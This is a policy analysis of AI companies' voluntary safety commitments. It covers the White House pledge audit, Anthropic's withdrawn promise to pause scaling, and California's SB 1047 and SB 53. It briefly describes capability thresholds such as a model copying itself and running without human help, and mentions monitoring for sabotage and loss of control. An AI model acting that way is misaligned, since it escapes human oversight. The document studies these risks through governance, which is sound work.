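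The Seoul pledge made it easier for British officials to put off mandatory commitments. Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that four developers had agreed at the previous summit, in Britain, to let the government test their models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had not yet done so. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

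### Auditing the White House promises

For about two years, nobody systematically checked whether the companies kept their promises to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) then scored all sixteen signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

The researchers broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the original wording. The promise on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company stored the weights securely, whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limited access to staff who needed it. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own published documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. They ignored leaks and press reports, and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024.

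Two team members separately scored every company on every indicator, making 480 decisions each. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague. For instance, companies had promised to "protect children" without saying from what. Meta earned that point by working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

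The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, having met 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed less than six months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
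| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues give two averages for it, one of which is 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero. The averages differ because Palantir scores zero in one version and full marks in the other, but the promise ranks last in both.

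The 92% at the top is misleading because half of the companies made no audio or image models and received the points for having nothing to mark. The other eight averaged 84%. Without these four indicators, the average for all sixteen falls to about 47%.

Companies did best on promises that already suited them. All sixteen described what their models could do, which helps sell the models. All sixteen scored for joining a safety forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two had documented red-teaming for every danger on the list.

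### What the scores can and cannot show

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks, but that was only one of 30 points, so it explains little of the gap.

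Companies that signed earlier also scored higher. The July 2023 group averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Signing first probably did not cause this, since six of the seven early signatories were the Forum's members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already matched the promises. A company that helps set the terms of a pledge can also choose terms it will find easy to meet.

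A company could score 0 and still have kept its word. Only the promise on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. Some signatories also made few models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. A score of 1 is weak evidence of conduct, because the researchers relied on what companies wrote about themselves.

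The scores also cannot show what the companies would have done without the promises, because the audit has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group like the one King and Lenox had for the chemical industry. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to report after six months what they have done to keep each promise, particularly whether they changed anything because of it.

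### After the governments changed

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, within weeks of the audit's last piece of evidence. The audit therefore covers a period when the White House was still interested in the companies' promises, and it cannot show whether the companies took less care to keep them afterwards.

No one has cancelled the 2023 White House commitments. By their terms, they last until regulations on the same issues come into force, and Congress has passed none. The text does not specify whether a state law would count, which has mattered since California's took effect in January 2026. In September 2026, several of the same companies signed a new voluntary accord with Trump.

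The government can still punish a broken promise, at least in principle. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* argues that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, could treat a broken promise as a deceptive claim to customers. The agency has brought hundreds of cases over privacy policies on that basis, though most ended in settlements. But its leaders decide which cases to bring, and a new president can appoint new leaders, so this penalty is also less certain after a change of government.

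After Labour won the July 2024 election, Britain briefly looked likely to replace the Seoul pledge with something stronger. The new government planned to legislate for the most powerful models, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) described as a clear departure from the previous government's voluntary approach. A government update on AI in September 2026 still listed no such bill.

The summits moved away from safety as well. IFOW's *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, by a researcher at a British institute that studies work, notes that "safety" had already disappeared from the event's title at Seoul. The Paris summit was called the AI Action Summit, and US Vice President JD Vance told delegates there he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. India hosted the next summit in February 2026.

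The Seoul text set no deadline after the Paris summit, so companies that missed that one did not face another. Of the seven companies that METR had listed as publishing nothing, only Nvidia had produced a framework by December 2025.

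## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic promised on its own to stop scaling up its models if its safeguards fell behind. It kept the promise through three revisions of its policy but withdrew it in February 2026, before its models had reached the levels at which the company expected to be unable to keep the promise alone.

### The policy of September 2023

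Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely following the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It put its best model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2, because the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Before training one, Anthropic would have to secure the model's weights well enough that thieves without government backing were unlikely to steal them. Before releasing one, it would have to have experts spend dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get seriously harmful help from the model, and find that they could not.

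Anthropic's central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. It would test a model each time the model's effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning slightly before a model reached the level that worried the company. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep access to the models they already used.

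In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for such policies and said it was "unilaterally adopting" these rules. It called the commitment to pause perhaps their most notable aspect.

The policy already contained exceptions. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help stop it. It would consult governments first and explain its decision publicly as far as possible. Anthropic could also amend the policy at any time with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees choose some of the company's directors. It expected most amendments to be small. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4, so nobody could tell how demanding the promise would become.

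Anthropic said it might move a model to a lower level if defences against its dangers improved, or if the information it could reveal became widely available. It explicitly ruled out doing so on the grounds that other companies had equally dangerous models, because that would invite a "race to the bottom".

### Rivals write their own

According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, which it counts among the policy's successes. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research centre, Williams and Freund counted eleven other companies that had one by early 2026.

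It is hard to say how much of this Anthropic caused by going first. It had taken the basic design from METR, then called ARC Evals, which was urging the whole industry to adopt the idea. Several of the eleven published only after the Seoul pledge obliged them to. The frameworks differed on whether a company had to pause when it reached a threshold without safeguards.

Two developers then changed their policies to cover what they would do if a competitor was less careful. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its rogue-state exception with a much wider one. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements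 if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

### The one time a threshold mattered

In May 2025 Anthropic put its level 3 safeguards into effect. It was not sure its models had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule it out. The safeguards were ready, so it didn't have to pause. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

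The requirements had become easier to meet by then. In October 2024 Anthropic had doubled the maximum interval between full rounds of testing to six months and dropped the fixed safety margin in its tests. In March 2025 it gave up its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. On 14 May 2025, the month the level 3 safeguards took effect, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the level 3 security standard, which had previously excluded only insiders working for a state. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), few employees could commit such a theft, and the main danger at level 3 came from many users getting round the safeguards.

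The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic changed its requirements when they became inconvenient. An outsider could not easily prove him wrong from the dates of the changes.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic had hoped it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold. The company would then add safeguards, publish its evidence, and use it to persuade governments and rivals to act. This plan mostly failed because the evidence was never clear enough. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

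Meanwhile, the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. The levels above level 3 also looked far harder to meet. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged RAND's highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. A company that promised to wait for that standard might wait for years. Williams and Freund add that the prospect of a long pause gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, so the promise could make its risk assessments less honest.

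Anthropic justified the change in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, by pointing to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if one paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

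In the earlier example of three developers, a company that pauses alone loses 1 and its rivals gain 3 each. Anthropic went further, claiming that a lone pause could leave everyone worse off, including the public. For that to be true, rivals must carry on regardless, and Anthropic must do more good by staying at the frontier than harm by competing there. Both conditions could hold. But a company that only wanted to escape an expensive promise would make the same argument, and Anthropic's conclusion also served its commercial interest.

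### What replaced it

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to keeping or improving its level 3 protections. The more demanding standards, including security good enough to stop most government hackers, are now recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic also promised to publish two new kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals such as keeping central records of all important AI development work and using AI to search them for signs of sabotage or theft. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will publicly grade its progress and try not to lower a goal just because it missed it.

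Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover the models it sells and some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers an extremely capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need. Williams and Freund therefore conclude that Anthropic is still largely assessing itself, though they note that no other frontier company explains its decisions in such a structured way.

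An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
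| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic therefore still promises to delay, but under narrower conditions. In the 2024 version, it committed to keeping its safeguards unless it could point to a careless rival. Now it has to delay only if it has good evidence about all its rivals, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. When nobody knows how far ahead or how careful the others are, Anthropic may now continue, whereas the 2024 version favoured waiting.

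The meaning of "highly capable" has also changed. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Five weeks later, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed this to a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or to automated research plausibly having doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic issued two more versions by the end of May. Version 3.4, from July 2026, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix doesn't cover. That is a statement of intent, though Anthropic did slow some of its training later that summer.

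### What an escape clause should cost

In 2001 the political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner explained why governments write escape clauses into trade agreements. A government that promises to cut tariffs can't foresee every recession or protest from industries at home. Without an escape clause, cautious governments won't sign, and those that do may have to break the agreement. The clause lets a government suspend its obligation temporarily if it accepts a penalty agreed beforehand. If the penalty is too light, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little, but if it is too heavy, they abandon the agreement instead.

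Suppose an agreement is worth 2 a year to a company in four years out of five. In the fifth year, something unexpected happens and keeping the promise costs the company 9. It loses 1 in total over the five years, so it won't sign. Now suppose the agreement lets the company suspend its promise for a year by paying a fee. Suspending would save it 1 in an ordinary year, so the fee must be more than 1 to deter this. In the bad year, the company pays the fee instead of losing 9, so it gains from signing if the fee is less than the 8 it earns in the good years. With any fee between 1 and 8, the company will therefore sign and keep its promise in ordinary years.

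A "bad year" for an AI developer is one in which a rival races ahead without safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 exception barely covered this, because it applied only to something close to a world emergency. A company worried about ordinary commercial rivals could not use it.

The 2024 clause applied to the right event but did little to deter Anthropic from using it. Anthropic would have had to lobby for regulation of its industry, which it says it wants anyway, so the main deterrent was embarrassment. OpenAI's clause also relies on embarrassment, since OpenAI must announce when it uses the clause, but OpenAI must also stay more careful than its rival, which limits how far it can relax its safeguards.

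Rosendorff and Milner thought that an international body's main job was to verify that a government had accepted the penalty for using an escape clause, more than to enforce the penalty. Neither company's clause provides for outside verification. Each company decides for itself whether a rival has been careless enough to trigger the clause, although it can't see what happens inside the rival. One careless developer could release both companies from their commitments at once, much as a single unwilling developer broke the chain of pauses described earlier.

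Anthropic amended the policy instead of using its escape clause. The amendment required board approval, consultation with the Trust and a public explanation. This was probably not much harder than invoking the clause, and it removed the obligation permanently, whereas an escape clause only suspends it.

### Was it a broken promise?

Mowshowitz argues that it was, because people had relied on it. Many who feared AI accepted that Anthropic could keep building more powerful models because it had promised to stop if it couldn't make them safe. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Habryka's account is one side's memory of private conversations, but Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, conceded that much of the 2023 text, and many employees' statements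 about it, had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism.

Thomas also said that staff had been discussing something like version 3.0 since January 2025. Yet in the version published that March, Anthropic still promised to pause training on any new model as capable as one it could not yet secure, and to prepare its staff for a possible pause. The discussions were not a decision to change the policy, but for a year outsiders relied on the promise without knowing that it was in doubt.

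Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy was always open to revision. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding. He is right about the text from October 2024 onwards. The 2023 text supports him much less. Its only exception for other developers' conduct concerned an emergency, and it expressly ruled out using rivals' dangerous models as an excuse.

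The two sides disagree less about whether Anthropic should have kept the promise than their argument over trust suggests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but he argues that a company that breaks a promise should face consequences even when breaking it is the better choice. Williams and Freund, who are more sympathetic to Anthropic, reached a similar view. They reasoned that Anthropic could otherwise have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise on paper and used its clause, which would have tempted the company to understate the risk its models added. They preferred an open withdrawal, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause.

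The harder disagreement is about who crosses a threshold first. The 2024 clause applied when a rival had passed the threshold or was just about to, and in that case Anthropic's own model would add fairly little danger. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic may now be the first to cross, when its model would add a great deal of danger. The defenders think a pause would also do the most harm then, because it would hand the lead to someone else. Williams and Freund note that a company that stopped selling its best product would give the public a costly and therefore believable warning, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while the company carries on would not have the same effect. They also fear that other developers will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without copying its reports.

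### Could a clause written in 2023 have satisfied both sides?

In September 2023, METR suggested that companies writing such policies include an exception to account for less careful rivals. A company that used the exception would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky's 2024 Carnegie Endowment essay on if-then commitments also proposed escape clauses.

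A better clause could have named ordinary competitors from the start. It could have applied only after a rival had trained a model above the same threshold with weaker safeguards, and let Anthropic relax its own safeguards only as far as the rival's level and only for six months at a time. An outside evaluator could have confirmed the facts. Anthropic could have deposited money with a third party and agreed to forfeit it if it used the clause. Critics would then have known what Anthropic was promising, and Anthropic could have kept up with a reckless rival without abandoning the policy.

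This would have been difficult. An evaluator would have needed access to rivals' unreleased models, which no company was offering in 2023. Even in 2026, Anthropic said that no well-established organisations existed to review its own reports. The thresholds were also too vague for anyone to say with confidence that a rival had crossed one. Anthropic had the same difficulty judging its own models.

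The clause would also have needed protection from amendment, because a company won't pay to suspend a promise if deleting it costs less. Anthropic could have bound itself to give a year's notice before weakening the policy. The change announced in February 2026 would then have taken effect in February 2027, giving rivals, regulators and Anthropic's staff a year to respond. But the company would have spent that year bound by a promise it no longer believed in, while it thought rivals might overtake it.

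No wording of the promise could have settled what Anthropic should do when it reached a threshold first, with competitors a few months behind. A clause letting it continue would have removed the protection that critics valued most, and without one Anthropic would have had to pause alone, which it came to think was a mistake.

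## California's frontier AI bills, 2024 to 2026: support held back for changes

A law binds a company's competitors too, so it can deal with the problem that Anthropic blamed for dropping its promise. California's legislature passed such a bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a much milder one, SB 53. Anthropic withheld its support from the first bill while it asked for changes, and endorsed the second five days before the final vote.

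### The sponsors commit first

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline in September 2023 to attract allies and the bill itself, SB 1047, in February 2024, according to *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*. Three advocacy groups co-sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. The third cared less about catastrophes than about CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who could not afford their own. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, which draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, reports that someone made a deal to combine the two sets of priorities.

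The co-sponsors got their own provisions into the text by joining at the start. But they could then no longer trade their support for changes, because nobody would have believed a threat to abandon a bill they had helped to write.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model and prevent it from causing mass casualties or comparable damage. The developer would also have to be able to shut the model down. According to the Carnegie Endowment, supporters argued that this only formalised what most developers had already promised at the White House and in Seoul.

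### Anthropic names its terms

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly committee that would next consider the bill. The company objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state sue a developer for large penalties because its precautions fell short of an official standard, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic thought officials were likely to choose the wrong standard. Its own policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy.

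Anthropic proposed a system based on deterrence. Each developer would write and publish its own protocol, and the state would punish developers that lied about their protocols or failed to follow them. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability for the damage.

Anthropic promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it listed, but said it "may or may not" support the bill if they made only some. The sponsors had to guess which changes mattered most to the company.

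The committee passed an amended bill in mid-August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the version both houses approved at the end of the month, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, punish only lying about a protocol, failing to publish or follow one, or creating an imminent danger | Fines for unsafe practices only after harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could ask a court to stop any violation |
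| After a catastrophe, count the quality of the protocol in judging whether the developer took reasonable care | Granted |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Granted, but a nine-member Board of Frontier Models remained and another agency took over some of the work |
| Remove criminal penalties | Granted |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Granted |
| Exempt developers who adapt someone else's model for less than $10 million, or 10% of its original cost if that is more | Granted at $10 million |
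| Remove the duty on cloud companies to identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Refused, and the protection also covered contractors' staff |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Refused, leaving 72 hours |

All five main amendments listed in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) match something Anthropic had asked for. Others had complained about the same provisions, so the amendments can't be credited to the company alone. But Anthropic had sent legislators a detailed list of requests while they could still act on it.

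The bill's supporters gave up the most on enforcement. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* explains that the attorney general could no longer sue a developer for negligent safety practices before a disaster. A developer that took few precautions might never be fined if no disaster happened. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, noted the looser liability but thought the framework was still intact.

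One provision, on outside audits, became stricter. An earlier California Assembly analysis put the first required audits in 2028, but the final text required them from January 2026. The sponsors may have wanted another early check on developers after the Division was removed.

### Two letters on the same day

On 21 August Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the new text was halfway between the original and the company's own proposal. It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, but was not certain (Anthropic). It did not ask him to sign, though supporters counted the letter as an endorsement.

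*Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* suggests a reason for Anthropic's caution. Safety-minded employees wanted the company to back the bill, while Amazon, a major investor that also sells cloud computing, disliked the duty to identify customers, which was still in the bill. The account is second-hand, and Anthropic's stated doubts about audits and the attorney general's powers could explain its caution equally well.

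Also on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it opposed the bill. It argued that the federal government should make the rules because AI affects national security and competition with China, and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. It asked for no amendments. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

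Google and Meta also objected, while Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill and Microsoft did not oppose it. The amendments did not persuade the bill's opponents in Congress either. Members from California had asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, and on 19 August House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the text had improved but still found substantial problems in its basic design.

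The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 on 28 August, and the Senate by 29 to 9 the next day. The Assembly vote was five short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

### The veto

Newsom did not reveal his terms while the legislature could still meet them. In mid-August his spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2024) only that the governor would judge the bill on its merits if it reached him. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

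Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a company used a system in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

None of the August amendments addressed these objections. Anthropic had asked for a change in the opposite direction, which would have let a state agency raise the threshold so that the law covered fewer models. The sponsors had made their concessions to developers, but Newsom had the power to stop the bill.

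Astral Codex Ten's sources did not believe Newsom's reasons. They could find nobody else who opposed the bill for regulating too few models, and they blamed wealthy donors, particularly the investor Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. The sources were on the losing side, but SB 53 later gave their suspicions some support.

A more supportive letter from Anthropic probably wouldn't have persuaded Newsom to sign SB 1047. Musk already supported the bill, and a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on found that Californians favoured it by 62% to 25%. But three of the largest AI developers, prominent investors and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, opposed it.

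### What an endorsement can buy, and when

Suppose a bill would be worth 100 to its sponsors as a law, and they give it a 50% chance of becoming one. If a developer's endorsement would raise the chance to 60%, the sponsors could accept changes that reduce the bill's value to about 83 without being worse off, because a 60% chance of 83 is worth about the same as a 50% chance of 100. If the bill already had a 95% chance and the endorsement made it certain, they could give up only 5. Once the legislature has approved the final text, an endorsement can still help persuade the governor, but the sponsors can no longer offer changes in return.

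A developer's bargaining power also depends on how likely the sponsors think it is to endorse the bill after getting its changes. If they put the chance at only 30%, the expected gain falls from 10 percentage points to 3, and the sponsors should give up less than 6% of the bill's value in return. A company that answers each concession with another objection will find further concessions harder to get. OpenAI objected to any state law on frontier models, so it had no changes to bargain for.

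Anthropic kept its word. Legislators had made only some of the changes it asked for, so it was free to respond as it liked, and the sponsors got only a partial endorsement. They would have done better to ask Anthropic which changes would be enough, and to make those in exchange for a signed letter of support. But they had little time, because the session ended on 31 August.

The sponsors saw the amendments as more than a way to win support. Wiener called the ones he accepted very reasonable and believed they met the core concerns of Anthropic and many others. One of the largest replaced a requirement for "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a requirement for "reasonable care". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the co-sponsors, had argued that software companies could already face lawsuits under ordinary law (80,000 Hours), so a duty of care that courts already recognised may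 have seemed a small concession.

In 80,000 Hours' *Nathan Calvin on California's AI bill SB 1047*, Calvin also doubted that better drafting would win over the firmest opponents. He suggested that they cared less about the bill's details than about stopping regulation altogether, because they feared that one concession would lead to others. If he was right, the amendments could win over only parties already close to supporting the bill, such as Anthropic, and changes made for the others weakened the text without gaining votes.

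After the veto, some supporters warned the industry that the next bill would be harsher and that unions and critics of big technology companies would help write it. The threat was weak because any harsher bill would have to get past the same governor.

### The governor's terms come first

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that a group of experts would help California develop workable rules. One of them, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would disclose their safety practices so that outsiders could check them.

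Wiener had begun the year with a small bill, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and revived CalCompute. In July, days after an attempt in the US Senate to suspend state AI laws had failed, he added safety disclosure duties that followed the report. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) cites the report among its reasons. The report showed Wiener what Newsom might accept, and it would also have made a veto awkward, because Newsom had commissioned the advice on which the bill was built.

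Legislators narrowed the bill again late in the process. They removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the bill covered, and changed it so that only large frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework, according to a California Assembly analysis.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on Monday 8 September 2025, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic backs California AI safety bill after Newsom vetoed 1st attempt* (2025). The Senate gave the bill final approval early that Saturday (Ha, *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*, 2025). Anthropic still preferred federal rules but thought AI would advance too quickly to wait for them (Anthropic). It also hoped regulators would be able to update the rules as the technology changed, but this time its support did not depend on that.

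Anthropic gave up little by endorsing the bill, because it already published a safety framework and the law would make its large rivals do the same. The endorsement came too late to win significant changes, but it may have helped reassure the governor, who signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

### What the second law kept

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
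| Developers with the main duties | Those spending over $100 million to train a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Those training a model with more than 10^26 calculations and earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Must show reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Developer publishes its own framework and must follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
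| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |
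| Cloud companies must identify large customers | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection and CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

Under SB 1047, the largest fine for a first violation would have been $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, ten times the maximum under SB 53. But SB 53 lets the state fine a company for ignoring its own framework even if nobody has been hurt.

SB 53 is closer to Anthropic's July 2024 proposal than SB 1047 was, even after its August amendments. Companies write their own safety plans, the state mainly enforces honesty, and the reporting deadline is the one Anthropic asked for. The main omission is shared liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic called the core of its proposal. In its August 2024 letter to Newsom, Anthropic warned that if the law required only disclosure, companies might declare very weak practices and face little more than public disapproval.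 A year later it endorsed SB 53, which lets companies decide how demanding their safety plans are.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, less than two months before Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its own policy. The law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. SB 1047 would also have allowed changes, but its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would have applied whatever the developer's policy said.

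SB 53 also regulates only the largest models, the feature Newsom had given as his main reason for the veto, and it adds a revenue test that narrows the main duties further. Legislators acknowledged in its text that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and may need further legislation. Newsom may have been willing to accept the same focus once the duties were lighter. Either way, the number of models covered is very unlikely to have been decisive in 2024.

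### New York and California's next bill

In New York, the governor was again the last to bargain. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban, like SB 1047's, on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both voiced support when she signed it. This was a change from 2024 for OpenAI, but by then a second, similar state law added little to what California already required of it.

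California's legislators have since returned to outside checks, which SB 53 had left out. Senator Jerry McNerney's office announced in *CA Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence* that the state Senate had approved SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 and sent it to the Assembly. The bill, which McNerney named the Voluntary AI Standards Act, would create a state commission to approve independent panels of experts. These panels would set safety standards, then certify and monitor developers. Developers have less reason to oppose a voluntary scheme than SB 1047's compulsory audits, but the scheme, like the chemical industry's programme, may attract companies that want the label more than the scrutiny.

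## The European code of practice: signing in full, in part or not at all

California's developers bargained over what a law would contain. In Europe, the AI Act was already law when the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked developers to sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The developers could therefore decide only how to show that they were obeying the Act.

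The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Companies therefore had 23 days to decide whether to sign before the duties applied, then a year to get their practices in order before they could be fined. Models already on the market in August 2025 also had a transitional period, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

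All providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most advanced models must also deal with dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

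### A thousand participants and a late text

Legislators had added general-purpose AI to the Act late, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that this left the rules relatively vague. The code had to supply the detail. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, civil society and universities took part in the online opening meeting, according to the European Commission's *First workshop with general-purpose AI model providers*. Four working groups then discussed successive drafts. The Commission's AI Office chose independent experts to chair the groups and write the text. Model providers also met the chairs in separate workshops.

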